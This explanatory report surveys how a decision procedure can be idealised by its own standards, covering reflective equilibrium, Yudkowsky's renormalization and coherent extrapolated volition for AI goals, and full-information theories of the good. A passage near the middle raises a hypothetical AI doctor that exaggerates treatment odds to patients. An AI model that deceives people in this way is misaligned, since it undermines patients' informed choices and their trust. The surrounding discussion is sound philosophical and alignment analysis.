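# Idealising a Decision Procedure by Its Own Standards

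## What it means for a way of deciding to correct itself

To idealise a decision procedure is to replace the way an agent actually decides with a version that is better by some stated standard. A decision procedure is the whole process that takes an agent from beliefs, desires and rules to a choice, including what the agent notices, whose advice it seeks and how long it thinks. The standard can come from outside, as when a hospital makes its surgeons work through a checklist, or from the agent. People have views about how they ought to decide as well as about what they ought to do, and sometimes they change how they decide as a result. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, called this kind of change "renormalizing" in 2004, but older versions of the problem appear in ethics, decision theory and social choice.

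A manager might notice that she has marked down nearly every candidate she interviewed late in the day. She thinks her tiredness should not count against anyone, so she starts scoring written answers before she meets people. Both the objection and the remedy are her own. She can then examine the new method the same way, find that it favours fluent writers, and change it again. This process may never stop, and if it does, she may not have good reason to trust the method she ends up with.

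### Standards for acts and standards for deciding

A criterion of rightness specifies which choices are right, whatever process produces them. It is easily confused with a decision procedure, which is a method for making choices. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, distinguished the two to defend the theory that an act is right if and only if it does more good overall than any alternative. Critics had pointed to the practical difficulties and paradoxes of applying the theory to real situations. Bales replied that they had confused an account of what makes acts right with a method for making decisions.

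The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* illustrates the difference with golf. The laws of physics govern the flight of the ball, but golfers plan their shots without calculating forces. Investment is a closer parallel. An investment's total return determines how good it is, but an investor may do best by buying an index fund instead of trying to pick winners.

A criterion of rightness can still help people choose a procedure. If people make so many mistakes when calculating the general welfare that welfare falls, the utilitarian criterion implies that they shouldn't calculate it. Contrary to what some opponents think, this no more makes the theory self-refuting than choosing an index fund refutes the aim of a high return. Others object that a criterion nobody consults when acting has lost its force. The usual answer is that people can consult it at other times, to choose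 a procedure and refine it with experience. This is the simplest form of self-correction, because the procedure changes while the measure of success stays the same.

Many of the standards people hold for deciding concern how a decision is made, not how successful it is. "Return what you borrow" is a standard for acts, while "Don't answer an angry letter on the day it arrives" is a standard for deciding, and it doesn't determine what the answer should be. For moral decisions, a person's metamoral criteria are the standards by which they judge how moral judgements should be formed, weighed and changed. A familiar example is "Nobody should judge a case in which they have a stake."

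The philosopher John Rawls listed such criteria in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). He began with competent judges, whom he defined as people of normal intelligence who know the facts, stay willing to reconsider, allow for their own biases and can imagine other people's interests as if they were their own. He then counted only judgements made by a judge who had nothing to fear or gain from the verdict, had looked carefully into the facts and had given everyone concerned a fair chance to speak. The judge also had to feel certain, and other competent judges had to generally agree about similar cases.

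Rawls deliberately left the judge's conclusions off the list. He wanted to be able to argue that a principle is reasonable partly because competent judges seem to apply it intuitively, and that argument would be circular if accepting the principle were what made someone competent. For the same reason, he excluded verdicts that a judge reaches by consciously and systematically applying an ethical principle, since they are not an independent test of it. A person who may revise the standards of judging along with the judgements loses some of this protection against circularity. She might adopt a new standard because it favours conclusions she already likes, and then cite the standard to support them.

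People also differ over what the standards should be. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish preferences about which preferences to have, such as a wish to be rid of a racist instinct, from preferences about how preferences come about, such as an objection to subliminal influence. They note that several fields idealise a person's preferences by asking what the person would want with full information, rational reflection, no pressure and enough time. But those conditions themselves reflect preferences about preferences, which not everyone shares. Some people feel that the emotional parts of their lives show what they truly want, so an idealisation based on cool reflection would improve these people by someone else's standard.

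### Reflective equilibrium

Philosophy's best-known account of self-correction began with logic. Nelson Goodman introduced the idea in 1955, though the name came later, according to the encyclopedia article *Reflective Equilibrium*. He asked how people justify rules of inference. They defend an inference by showing that it follows a valid rule, and defend the rule by showing that it yields inferences they accept. Goodman granted that this is circular, but thought the circle virtuous because either the rule or the inference can be revised. In the passage that *Goodman, Nelson (1906–1998)* quotes, a rule must change if it licenses an inference people will not accept, and an inference must be rejected if it breaks a rule they will not amend. For example, a gambler who bets on red because black has come up six times in a row is breaking a rule of probability, and most people who see this drop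 the inference and keep the rule.

Rawls named the method of reflective equilibrium and in 1971 made it central to moral philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes a person who starts from considered judgements, meaning those made in circumstances that suit moral thinking, and looks for general principles that would accommodate, explain and extend them. Where judgements and principles conflict, the person adjusts one or the other until they fit together, and that state is reflective equilibrium. In the narrow version, the principles have to match the judgements the person started with, apart from minor revisions. In the wide version, the person has to consider every principle to which the judgements might plausibly conform, along with all the relevant philosophical arguments, a task Rawls doubted anyone could complete. This process may leave the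 person with very different views.

The wide version comes close to letting a whole way of judging revise itself. Some philosophers want to exclude unjustified beliefs from the start, but defenders of the method mostly refuse, arguing that reflection must settle, among other things, what counts as justified. Peter Singer, for example, argues that certain moral reactions are evolved emotional responses to circumstances that no longer exist. A person he convinces can respond by changing which of her judgements she admits as evidence, and so use her way of judging to revise it.

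Singer thought that a method able to absorb his criticism so easily was close to vacuous. T. M. Scanlon, who defends the method, concedes much of this but maintains that it still excludes the idea that any class of judgements can be certified or thrown out before reflection starts. There are also formal treatments. In *A formal framework for deliberated judgment*, for example, Cailloux and Meinard (2019) look for the part of a person's view that stays stable whatever arguments and counter-arguments the person meets.

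### Notation, and four questions

Let *s* stand for a decision procedure together with its owner's standards for deciding well. Let R(*s*) be the procedure, with its own standards, that is better than *s* by the standards in *s*. If no alternative is better by those standards, then R(*s*) = *s*, and *s* is a fixed point. (Rawls used the phrase "provisional fixed points" for single convictions, such as the injustice of religious intolerance, whereas a fixed point of R is a whole procedure.) To renormalise *s* is to apply R, repeatedly if need be, which gives the series *s*, R(*s*), R(R(*s*)) and so on.

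A simple first example is a utilitarian who gives up calculating. Here *s* is the procedure "add up the consequences before every act", with the standard "use whichever procedure produces the most welfare". Suppose following rules of thumb produces more welfare than calculating. Then R(*s*) is the procedure of following those rules, with the same standard. If no other procedure does better still, R(R(*s*)) = R(*s*), so the correction ends after one step.

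Self-correction may not go so smoothly when the standards change along with the procedure, because the second step then uses different standards from the first. Suppose Tom decides everything by gut feeling, and he has a gut feeling that he should list pros and cons instead. He switches to lists, but his first list, about how to make decisions, favours gut feeling. If *g* is the gut procedure and *l* the list, R(*g*) = *l* and R(*l*) = *g*, and Tom goes back and forth for as long as he keeps asking how to decide.

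Four questions arise about any idealisation of this kind:

1. Does a fixed point exist?
2. Is there only one?
3. Does the order of revisions matter?
4. Why should the actual person accept the result?

An idealisation is well-defined if it has exactly one result, whatever the order of the permitted revisions. The first three questions test for this. The fourth is about authority, meaning the reason, if any, for the actual person to accept the idealised version's conclusions.

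Tom's problem is one of existence, since neither of his procedures is a fixed point. Uniqueness and order are harder to distinguish. A person may have several fixed points and still reach the same one whichever revision comes first, because the others can't be reached from where that person starts. Order matters when the same starting point can lead to different fixed points, depending on which revision comes first.

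Rawls saw that reflective equilibrium faced both difficulties. He allowed that even one person might have no unique equilibrium, and that the initial judgements or the course of reflection might affect which equilibrium the person reached, but he set the matter aside. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some critics object that a person can drift from one equilibrium to another with no change in the relevant facts, and others that one person's principles and judgements might fit together in several combinations at the same time. Defenders answer that the method only claims to make beliefs better justified, which it might do even if it can lead to more than one equilibrium. That is a fair defence of a method of reasoning, but it is less help to anyone who wants to speak of *the* idealised version of a person, since that phrase assumes there is exactly one.

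A unique result does not thereby have authority, because it can still be a bad one. Richard Brandt objected that nobody has given a reason to think that the strength of a person's initial belief in a moral claim corresponds to the claim's credibility. A reflective equilibrium might then be a coherent fiction. Someone who starts out firmly convinced that random killing is a duty could, it seems, adjust their other beliefs to fit that conviction. Defenders reply that the justification comes from the process, which exposes people to rival principles and arguments, and that the objection is stronger against the narrow version than the wide one. But Scanlon does not think a conscientious search is enough to show that a person is justified in accepting the principles it produces. Stephen Stich rejected reflective equilibrium altogether as a test of which system of reasoning is best.

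An idealisation is self-ratifying if the person who emerges from the process approves of the result. That approval is not enough to give the result authority, because brainwashing that works well enough can also produce it.

### Ana's promise

Ana has promised to meet a friend, and on the way she comes across an injured stranger. She holds the principle "always keep promises" (P) and the judgement "break this promise to drive an injured stranger to hospital" (J). She cannot act on both. She also has two rules for revising her views, and each sounds sensible enough:

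- Rule A: drop a principle that clashes with a firm judgement.
- Rule B: drop a judgement that clashes with a simple principle.

J is firm and P is simple, so both rules apply. Suppose Ana applies them one at a time. If she applies rule A first, she drops P and keeps J. Rule B then has no effect, because J no longer clashes with a simple principle she holds. She takes the stranger to hospital, and her standards give her no reason to reconsider. If she applies rule B first, she drops J and keeps P. Rule A then has no effect, because the firm judgement is gone, and she drives on to meet her friend.

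So {P, J} leads to two stable end states, or fixed points: {J} and {P}. The order of revision decides which one Ana reaches, so R({P, J}) has no single value until something settles that order. Asking Ana afterwards doesn't help, because in either end state she would find no clash among her views and approve of them.

Ranking the rules so that A always goes first gives a single result, but the ranking is one more standard for deciding, and Ana may not hold it. If she has two conflicting views about the ranking, the same problem recurs one level up. She might instead weigh the commitments by strength. Franklin and colleagues suggest something like this when they say that a weak preference about preferences should not automatically override a strong ordinary one. Ana would then have to compare the firmness of a judgement with the simplicity of a principle, and it is hard to say what scale would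 measure both.

Most people would look for a better principle, such as P\*, "keep promises unless someone urgently needs help". The set {P\*, J} contains no clash, so it is a third fixed point, and arguably the best. Ana cannot reach it because her two rules only allow her to drop things. She would need another rule that lets her amend a principle, as Goodman's people can. She would also have to apply it before settling on {P} or {J}, because after that she has no clash left to prompt an amendment.

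Metamoral criteria can sometimes settle the matter before Ana applies either rule. Suppose she finds her friend boring and would be glad of an excuse to miss lunch. She then stands to gain by breaking the promise, so if she applies Rawls's 1951 test, she has to set J aside from the start. Only P remains, and the order of the rules no longer matters. Her idealisation is now well-defined, and its result is that she should leave the stranger by the road.

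## Yudkowsky's proposal for a process that rewrites itself

Ana was stuck with two rules for revising her views because she had no rule for revising the rules. Yudkowsky faced the same difficulty when he asked what goals to give an artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than its builders. He assumed that the builders would get some of the goals wrong. A fixed list of moral principles would preserve their mistakes, perhaps permanently. He therefore looked for a process that could find and repair faults in its own standards, including its standards for making repairs.

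### A goal system that examines its own sources

Both the idea and the word "renormalization" predate 2004, appearing in Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a design document for an AI that would help people and not harm them. The AI treats its goals as guesses about something it doesn't fully know, and its programmers' statements as evidence. If it is 90% sure that it has the right description of its goal, and an action has a 90% chance of fitting that description, the action has an 81% chance of serving the real goal. Because the description may be wrong, the AI has a reason to accept corrections.

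The programmers may be wrong too, and to correct them the AI has to know why they hold their views. Yudkowsky called the causes of a person's moral conclusions "shapers". Suppose someone proposes that the wishes of people whose surnames begin with P should count half as much as everyone else's. Most people would refuse at once. One shaper behind the refusal is the belief that all people are morally equal, and a deeper one is a tendency to demand a reason before treating anyone as an exception. Shapers also act on one another. For example, a person may trust one of her moral convictions less after learning that it spread by appealing to hatred and fear.

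An AI that knew only its programmers' conclusions would copy their errors. If it also knew their shapers, it could notice that a programmer had combined a sound principle with a false belief, replace the belief and work out the conclusion again. When the programmers feel sure of something but can't fully explain why, they can mark it as an "anchor", and the AI looks for the missing reasons.

Yudkowsky wanted the same kind of correction to apply to the AI's basic design. He compared a design error to a typing error. Someone who means to type "friendly" but hits a stray q after the r deletes it, because it didn't come from their plan. The AI would treat a programmer's slip the same way and rewrite itself as the programmer should have written it. This reasoning relies on what he called the rule of derivative validity, that an effect can't be more valid than its causes. He admitted that the rule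 has no stopping point. Traced back far enough, the causes lead to a universe without life, which has no source of validity. Without some limit, nothing is valid under the rule, including the rule itself.

Yudkowsky's solution was renormalization, a process in which "the whole passes judgement on the parts, and on its own causal history". The deepest principles support one another, and the AI distrusts any moral claim supported only by itself. This partly answers the worry that a person might adopt a standard because it favours conclusions she already likes. But it works only if the remaining principles are rich enough to expose a bad one, which Yudkowsky expected but did not show. He called his conclusion very tentative.

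Yudkowsky also thought that a unique solution was ideal, but he would settle for "sufficient" convergence. The possible solutions had to agree at least as well as human intuitions do. He guessed, for example, that at least 95% of people would object to exterminating humanity to solve a mathematical problem. The solutions also had to be at least as good as anything a living person could devise, and any remaining differences had to matter little to each person compared with what everyone would gain.

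### Fred and the two boxes

Three years later, Yudkowsky began *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) with the example of Fred, who has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that it is there, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his *volition*, in Yudkowsky's sense, is box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

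This idealisation is so small that people hardly notice making it. But suppose Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and we ask him what code a benevolent AI should run. He would need years of education before he could answer, and he would have to settle moral questions he doesn't yet know how to ask. Chance events along the way would probably change which AI he ended up writing, and today's Fred might not recognise any of the possible future Freds who wrote them. Yet some of his present wishes already apply. For example, he wouldn't want a machine to cover the solar system with paperclips, even though he doesn't know what a paperclip is.

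Yudkowsky called a procedure that works out a volition from facts about a person a "dynamic". He proposed three rough measures of how far to trust its output, and expected to replace them with something more principled:

- *Spread* is unpredictability. There may be only a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow.
- *Muddle* is self-contradiction. If you got the banana you wouldn't want it, and if you didn't get it you would complain.
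- *Distance* is the difficulty of explaining the volition to your present self. At short distance you would readily agree once you heard the explanation. At medium distance you would need long education and argument first, and at long distance you would find the volition incomprehensible.

Tom, who can't settle between gut feeling and lists, has a muddle about method.

The full proposal concerns humankind as a whole, and its first three clauses describe changes to each person. "Knew more" covers Fred's mistake about the boxes. "Thought faster" covers cases where more thinking would change a plan. For example, you might be about to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but with another week's thought you would see how to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky extended this clause to include thinking better.

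The third clause, "were more the people we wished we were", brings in a person's own standards. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred has decided to murder Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. Examining Fred's mind shows that he hates Steve and that his stated reason is a rationalisation. But Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes one day to hate nobody. If he hated less, he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky therefore left the murder out of Fred's volition. In the terms of the previous section, Fred has a metamoral criterion that disqualifies his own reason for acting.

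The dynamic must also model people growing up together, since nobody forms their values alone. It acts only where their volitions agree, and agreement depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are as well as how many people share them. A weak, muddled preference among 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear one among 10%.

### Turning the process on itself

So far Yudkowsky has chosen most of the improvements. Fred didn't ask to know more or think faster, and Franklin and colleagues noted that some people distrust cool reflection. Two further clauses let the people concerned make part of the choice.

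Under the clause "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", a person's wishes determine which of their desires count. The dynamic has to settle whether the person wants a desire included before using that desire to work out what they want. The clause "interpreted as we wish that interpreted" refers to the dynamic's ability to "renormalize, rewrite itself, or replace itself entirely". A person who distrusts cool reflection could, in principle, have the dynamic changed to suit her. But by the time the dynamic decides on her request, it has already made her know more and think faster, so the decision depends on the kind of reflection she distrusts.

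In *Re: Collective Volition: Wanting vs Doing* (2004), a message to a mailing list, Yudkowsky wrote that the right question is what extrapolated humankind would *decide*, and that what it would want is only a special case. People don't have a consistent scale of wants that settles every choice. For example, they sometimes have to choose between seeking the best option and accepting one that is good enough, which is a choice about how to use their wants. He therefore treated a person as a "decision process", and humankind's extrapolated decision could be to change the process.

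This looks circular. If the dynamic should make people wiser, and people disagree about wisdom, whose definition should it use? Yudkowsky replied that the dynamic can work in repeated steps but can't assume its own result: "You cannot ask what definition of flongy you would choose if you were flongier." He thought it does make sense to ask how you would define wisdom if you knew more and thought faster. A version of you who is wise by that definition can then define wisdom again, and so on, while the dynamic keeps track of the growing distance from your present self. Each step uses only standards that the previous step supplied. In the notation of the previous section, this is the series *s*, R(*s*), R(R(*s*)). Yudkowsky wrote that it "can iterate into a steady state", but did not claim that it will.

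### A start that works well enough

Programmers must write the first process in the series, which Yudkowsky called the "initial dynamic". They must specify it precisely enough to run, and it must work well enough to answer extremely complex questions, because the first serious question it gets is how to replace itself. It doesn't have to be perfect. The programmers can work on it for years, and it can make obvious improvements to itself before it attempts a complete rewrite.

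The programmers then ask the initial dynamic for something better. They might ask what dynamic for extrapolating volitions people would want or, more broadly, what code a benevolent AI should have. The broadest request is for a piece of code that humanity wants to run. The answer to that may not extrapolate volitions or even be an AI. It could be a constitution or a procedure for making laws. Whatever replaces the initial dynamic may itself be revised in a further round.

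Yudkowsky wanted to start with as little as possible, since the process could add whatever it needed later. He could think of rules that would make for a pleasant future, such as one requiring the basic laws people live under to be few and easy to understand. He left them out because they were complicated and because they were guesses. They would also be harder to remove than to add. For example, if every change to the rules requires a compromise, then so does abolishing that requirement, and the people who want to keep it can hold out for keeping half. He found this fault in his own draft, which proposed requiring more agreement for positive action than for prevention. He later decided that such rules belonged in the initial dynamic only if they didn't obstruct its replacement.

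Yudkowsky rejected an initial process that gives each individual their own extrapolated wish, because separate individuals would have no joint procedure for changing the rules that separate them. A collective process can decide to become an individual one, but the reverse is impossible. One correspondent objected that a collective process could let a majority coerce a minority. Yudkowsky agreed, and granted that if libertarianism is correct, he was wrong to allow this. He expected a later version to include a bill of rights, but he refused to write one into the initial process because he thought he would get at least three of any ten rights wrong.

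However, a process that starts without permanent rules can still become closed to revision, even at its first step. Yudkowsky accepted that 80% of extrapolated humanity might vote in an early round to exclude the other 20%, who could not then vote themselves back in. He also thought that the first successor might impose its bill of rights on every later system.

A flaw in the starting point can also be hard to see. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the proposal, includes a 2023 note by Yudkowsky about one way of combining people's volitions. In this scheme, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, delegates bargain over the outcome, and if they fail to agree, a lottery makes one of them dictator. Thomas Cederborg pointed out that this gives great power to anyone who sincerely wants others to suffer. Suppose that 1% of people would create a hell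 for everyone else, worth −100 to its victims, and the other 99% would create a heaven worth +1. The lottery is then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to an ordinary person, slightly worse than nothing. Ordinary people would therefore do better to give the 1% everything they ask for, short of hell. Yudkowsky agreed that this was reason enough not to use the lottery, and added that he might have missed the problem himself. The Arbital page also advises against making coherent extrapolated volition the goal of the first advanced AI anyone builds.

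### Where the process may end

Yudkowsky left open whether the process has any fixed point. He allowed that there may be nothing humanity wants in his sense, and in that case he wanted the AI to stop, visibly and safely, without guessing. Before stopping, it could extrapolate people further, until their wishes agreed, and if that failed, it could try a second order of evaluation. He kept this search small so that it would not produce a false agreement. He also worried that programmers might reject results until they found one they liked, so he allowed them three attempts, which he calculated as 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the logarithm of 3 to base 2).

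According to Arbital, the AI should leave alone the matters on which people's volitions disagree, but if they agree on nothing, the programmers have probably chosen a silly way to extrapolate them. That may well be true, since almost nobody wants to be poisoned. But if programmers discard every method that finds no agreement, the agreement they eventually find is weaker evidence that people's volitions cohere.

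The problem can arise even with one person. Suppose someone prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Arbital suggests working out what this person would ask for after learning that their preferences are circular. If the answer varies wildly with how one explains this, the helper should fall back on something simpler, such as what the person picks when all three are on offer. This is sensible for choosing a pizza, but the helper has to supply the tie-breaker because the person's own standards don't settle the choice.

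Yudkowsky wasn't worried about whether the result would be unique. Different satisfactory starts might all lead to the same end, or to different self-consistent ends, each best by its own criterion. He suggested that the process could survey the possible starts and ends to see whether one stood out. If none did, his answer was "okay. Whatever", provided that people ended up somewhere good to live. In this report's terms, he accepted that the idealisation might not be well-defined. An engineer can reasonably accept that, because any good result will do. But each end state counts as good by its own standards, as both of Ana's did, so deciding which are good enough requires a further standard, and Yudkowsky didn't say where that would come from.

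He also left unsolved a problem about the order of evaluation. The process looks ahead to see whether something people do now threatens what they will value later, but its own output will be one of the main influences on that future. Suppose people will come to love cities if the process builds cities, and countryside if it protects the countryside. It can't check their later values until it has chosen, and they will approve of either choice. Yudkowsky wrote that he was still thinking about how to keep this from becoming an infinite recursion. He was willing to let the AI try two orders of evaluation, which suggests that he expected the order to affect the result.

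### Why anyone should accept the answer

Yudkowsky claimed no moral authority for humankind's combined volition. He felt no obligation to change his mind if it did something he disagreed with. He might have overlooked a reason, but the extrapolation might also have gone wrong, or a different starting point might have given a different answer. He recommended the process as fair for programmers to use, since they have no special right to decide for everyone else. He made a stronger claim about his own case, saying that what he would "call the right answer" was the answer he would give if he knew more, thought faster and were more the person he wished he were.

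One way to check the result is to ask the actual person. Yudkowsky thought that among friends this was decisive, and that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, nobody should claim to be carrying out Fred's real wishes. For the AI, he considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But he saw that someone today might be horrified by the outcome either because the process had failed or because it had gone further than they had. If Americans of 1800 could have seen the year 2000, even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage.

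*The Meaning of Right*, a 2008 essay by Yudkowsky, deals with the individual's case. He argues that when a person calls something right, they refer to a huge calculation that nobody could write down. It includes questions such as whether everyone survived and whether people control their own lives, as well as the arguments that would sway the person if they heard them. On this view, a person's present values approximate the morality they would have after hearing every argument, "to whatever extent such an extrapolation is coherent".

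On this view, the idealised answer has authority because it answers the question the person was already asking. The view also deals with one kind of brainwashing. If someone gave you a pill that made you want to kill people, killing would not become right, because "right" refers to the calculation you use now, regardless of what your altered self would approve of. You can still criticise any part of that calculation using the rest of it, much as the 2001 design used the whole to evaluate the parts.

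Arguments also change people's minds, so the view needs a way to tell an argument from a pill. In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky says that what counts as an argument is itself part of the calculation. An account of extrapolated volition on LessWrong, the online forum associated with his work, adds that people would endorse conditions for separating valid arguments from things that merely change their minds, such as a spinning pattern of pixels that hijacks the brain. These conditions are metamoral criteria, and people may hold unclear or conflicting ones. The proviso about coherence matters for the same reason. If a person would reach one morality by hearing the arguments in one order and another by hearing them in reverse, there is no single ideal for their present values to approximate. The 2008 account of authority therefore requires a single ideal, whereas the 2004 proposal did not.

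Some critics think coherent extrapolated volition would draw its authority from the wrong source even if its result were unique. In *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026), Kazeev and Phan object that it is "volitional all the way down", because the test of a correct answer is still what people would want, however much the process improves them. They propose a floor that holds whatever people would want. An AI should aim at competence, within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and can adapt to people's differing values above that floor. They argue that accuracy and competence are already implicit in "knew more" and "thought faster", and that people can check them today, which they cannot do with an extrapolated volition.

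Much of Kazeev and Phan's evidence concerns what people want now. For instance, they cite an estimate that about 30% of adults worldwide believe physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. That is a good reason not to copy present preferences, but it doesn't show what those adults would want after reflection. Kazeev and Phan also defend the floor partly as what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want, so this defence still depends on what people want. Their other defence is that almost any set of goals requires accurate beliefs, honest dealing and predictable rules to succeed. This depends less on what anyone wants, though they concede that it doesn't guarantee that idealised people would always choose honesty.

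The two proposals disagree about such cases. Patients who have inflated confidence in a treatment are more likely to keep taking it. If idealised people would approve of an AI doctor that exaggerated the odds of success for this reason, Yudkowsky's process would allow the doctor to lie. Kazeev and Phan would forbid the lie whatever the idealised people wanted. Yudkowsky kept permanent rules of this sort out of the initial dynamic because he feared getting them wrong.

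## Idealising by full information or by a person's present standards

Whether idealised people would approve of the lying doctor depends on what counts as improving a person. One answer is giving them more information, and another is changing them in ways that are better by their own standards. Philosophers had developed these answers separately before Yudkowsky combined them.

### What a fully informed self would want

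Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, imagines wanting to see a man hanged, then losing the desire on learning that the man is the defence attorney, not the accused. The information seems to have caused a change for the better. Full-information theories extend this to everything a person wants. They hold that what is good for her is whatever she would want if she knew all the relevant facts and could vividly imagine what each option would be like.

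This simple version needs a correction. Someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of her would not want to, because she would already know. Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) avoids the problem by making the informed self an adviser. A+ is an actual person, A, given unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete factual knowledge, including knowledge of his own mind and body. Railton asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's position.

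In Railton's example, Lonnie is a homesick traveller with an upset stomach who craves a glass of milk. His informed self knows that he is dehydrated, that milk would make him worse and that clear fluids would help. He would therefore want Lonnie to want clear fluids, although Lonnie finds them unappealing. So Lonnie can be wrong about his own good, but only because of facts about him, such as the state of his body and how he would respond to each drink. Railton calls this kind of good an "objectified subjective interest", according to Metapsychology's review of his essay collection *Facts, Values, and Norms*.

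Michael Smith made a larger claim in *The Moral Problem* (1994), that a person has a reason to do whatever she would want herself to do if she were fully rational. By his definition, a fully rational person has every relevant true belief and no false ones, and she deliberates correctly. Correct deliberation includes making her desires fit together, which may mean giving some up and acquiring others. Someone who wants to help her sister, her neighbour and a stranger on the train might acquire a general desire to help people, because the particular desires make more sense alongside it. This process is much like reflective equilibrium, but applied to desires instead of judgements.

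Smith also argued that such reasons exist only if all fully rational people would agree about what to want in any given situation. He expected they would, partly because moral argument tends to produce agreement. Railton's account is less demanding because it allows different things to be good for different people, but it still requires each person's adviser to reach a definite verdict.

### Too many lives for one adviser

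The adviser has to know what every option would be like, and Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that nobody could. In his view, a person can know what some lives are like only by living them, and living one life can prevent her from learning what another would be like. In his example, an adviser who has already had many kisses can't find out what a first kiss would be like.

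An adviser who lives the lives one after another will therefore see the later ones in the light of the earlier ones. Someone who spends ten years in a monastery and then ten as a stockbroker will experience stockbroking differently from someone who does the two in the reverse order. If they also disagree about which life was better, the verdict depends on the order of their experiences, much as Ana's depended on the order of her rules.

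Sobel also considered giving the adviser amnesia after each life, so that she comes to the next one fresh, and restoring all her memories at the end. But suddenly remembering a life, with the outlook of someone who has lived thousands of others, may be nothing like living it. The process might also drive her insane. Stipulating that she stays sane may not help, because anyone sufficiently like the original person might go mad. And after so many better lives, she might see the original person's life the way people see a future with severe brain damage, and advise that person to die. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's diagnosis that the limitations these theories remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

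Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, traced the problem to the adviser's character. Norlin (1995) explains the point in a review of her paper. A person can try liquorice ice cream and then peach and compare them, because eating the first doesn't change her tastes. But a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined obtuseness would each develop some sensibilities and stunt others, and she has to be a certain kind of person already to appreciate either. An adviser who could fully appreciate both would be so changeable that she had no personality of her own with which to prefer one.

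Rosati also questioned the adviser's authority. A man's adviser must be able to feel for the man's friends to understand how much it hurts them when he lists their faults. If the man himself can't feel for them, he may not care what his adviser wants. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order chocolate pie because an imaginary version of him would love it.

Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that an ideal adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He adds that her objections apply only if full information means everything there is to know. They might not apply to an adviser who knew as much as the person herself could take in. Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, an outline of the debate, attributes Sobel's conclusion to the premise that the adviser must never err, and objects that every moral system would fail that test. Gwern also describes a proposal by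 Stephen Campbell, in which the adviser compares lives two at a time and uses a points system to deal with ties and circular rankings. Campbell accepts that the ranking will be rough, like people's rankings of ice cream.

These replies suit an adviser whose job is to estimate something. But on Railton's account, the adviser's verdict is what makes an option good for the person, so there is no separate fact for a rough verdict to approximate. In a LessWrong essay, crazy88 and a co-author use this difference to defend Yudkowsky. They argue that his extrapolation only has to find out what people value, accurately enough to give them a good place to live, and doesn't define what is good for anyone.

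They suggest replacing the single adviser with a parliament, an idea they take from Bostrom. An AI would simulate many versions of a person, extrapolated from different ages and along different paths, and let them vote and trade. None of them would have to live every life, although they might still look down on the original person. But they need a voting rule, and the rule can decide the outcome. Suppose that three idealised versions of Maya rank three careers from best to worst:

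- Maya at 30: farming, law, music.
- Maya at 45: law, music, farming.
- Maya at 60: music, farming, law.

Two of the three prefer farming to law, two prefer law to music, and two prefer music to farming. If they vote on two careers and then put the winner against the third, the career left out of the first vote always wins. For example, if the first vote is between farming and law, farming wins, then loses to music. So this parliament can choose any of the three careers, depending on who sets the agenda.

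### Why improve on actual desires at all?

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asked what entitles full-information theorists to idealise at all, a question that remains even if the adviser is perfect. Someone who wants to know the time has good reason to put a new battery in her watch, because the time doesn't depend on what her watch shows. If the time were whatever her watch showed, a new battery couldn't make the reading more correct. Full-information theorists hold that nothing is good for a person independently of what some version of her would want, so Enoch concluded that they have no more reason to improve her desires than she would have to change the battery in such a watch.

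One reason to idealise is that actual desires give the wrong results, since someone may want to drink petrol because they think it is gin. Enoch granted that idealised desires do better, but thought it ad hoc to adjust a theory until it yields the answers one already believes. Another reason is that people who are unsure whether something would be good for them ordinarily try to imagine it more fully. Enoch replied that they do this because they assume, perhaps wrongly, that there is an independent truth to find. He made an exception for theorists who openly revise the ordinary idea of value. Sobel (2009) points out in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that this exception is large, because several prominent idealisers, including Railton, present their theories as revisions of this kind.

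Sobel still took his own earlier criticisms seriously, but he thought Enoch had missed the best reason to idealise. A woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they would make each other miserable, wants the marriage only as she imagines it. If she still wanted it after learning what it would be like, her desire would be for the actual marriage. Idealising in this way tracks independent facts about what each option would be like, but her desires still determine which option is good for her.

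Sobel compares this to testing which ice cream a person likes best. The testers make sure she is equally hungry for each flavour, clean her palate between tastings and vary the order, in case the lingering taste of toothpaste spoils the first flavour. They can do this without any view about which flavour she ought to prefer. Enoch rejected Sobel's defence in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

Sobel's answer works well where information corrects a false picture. But the ice cream test requires cleaning the taster's palate, and nothing comparable can remove the effects of ten years in a monastery. Sobel accepts that an idealisation loses this rationale to the extent that it can't provide an accurate forecast. The rationale also supports only accurate beliefs and a vivid imagination, not Smith's further requirement that desires fit together, since a person can want two incompatible things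 while seeing each of them accurately.

### What information leaves unsettled

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith developed this last worry in 2021. He was sympathetic to idealising, and he thought full information was the most compelling standard that doesn't depend on the person's own attitudes. It works best when a person has a clear aim and would learn from the information that he is failing to achieve it. For example, a man might take his puppy to the park to make it happy, not knowing that the puppy is an unconscious robot.

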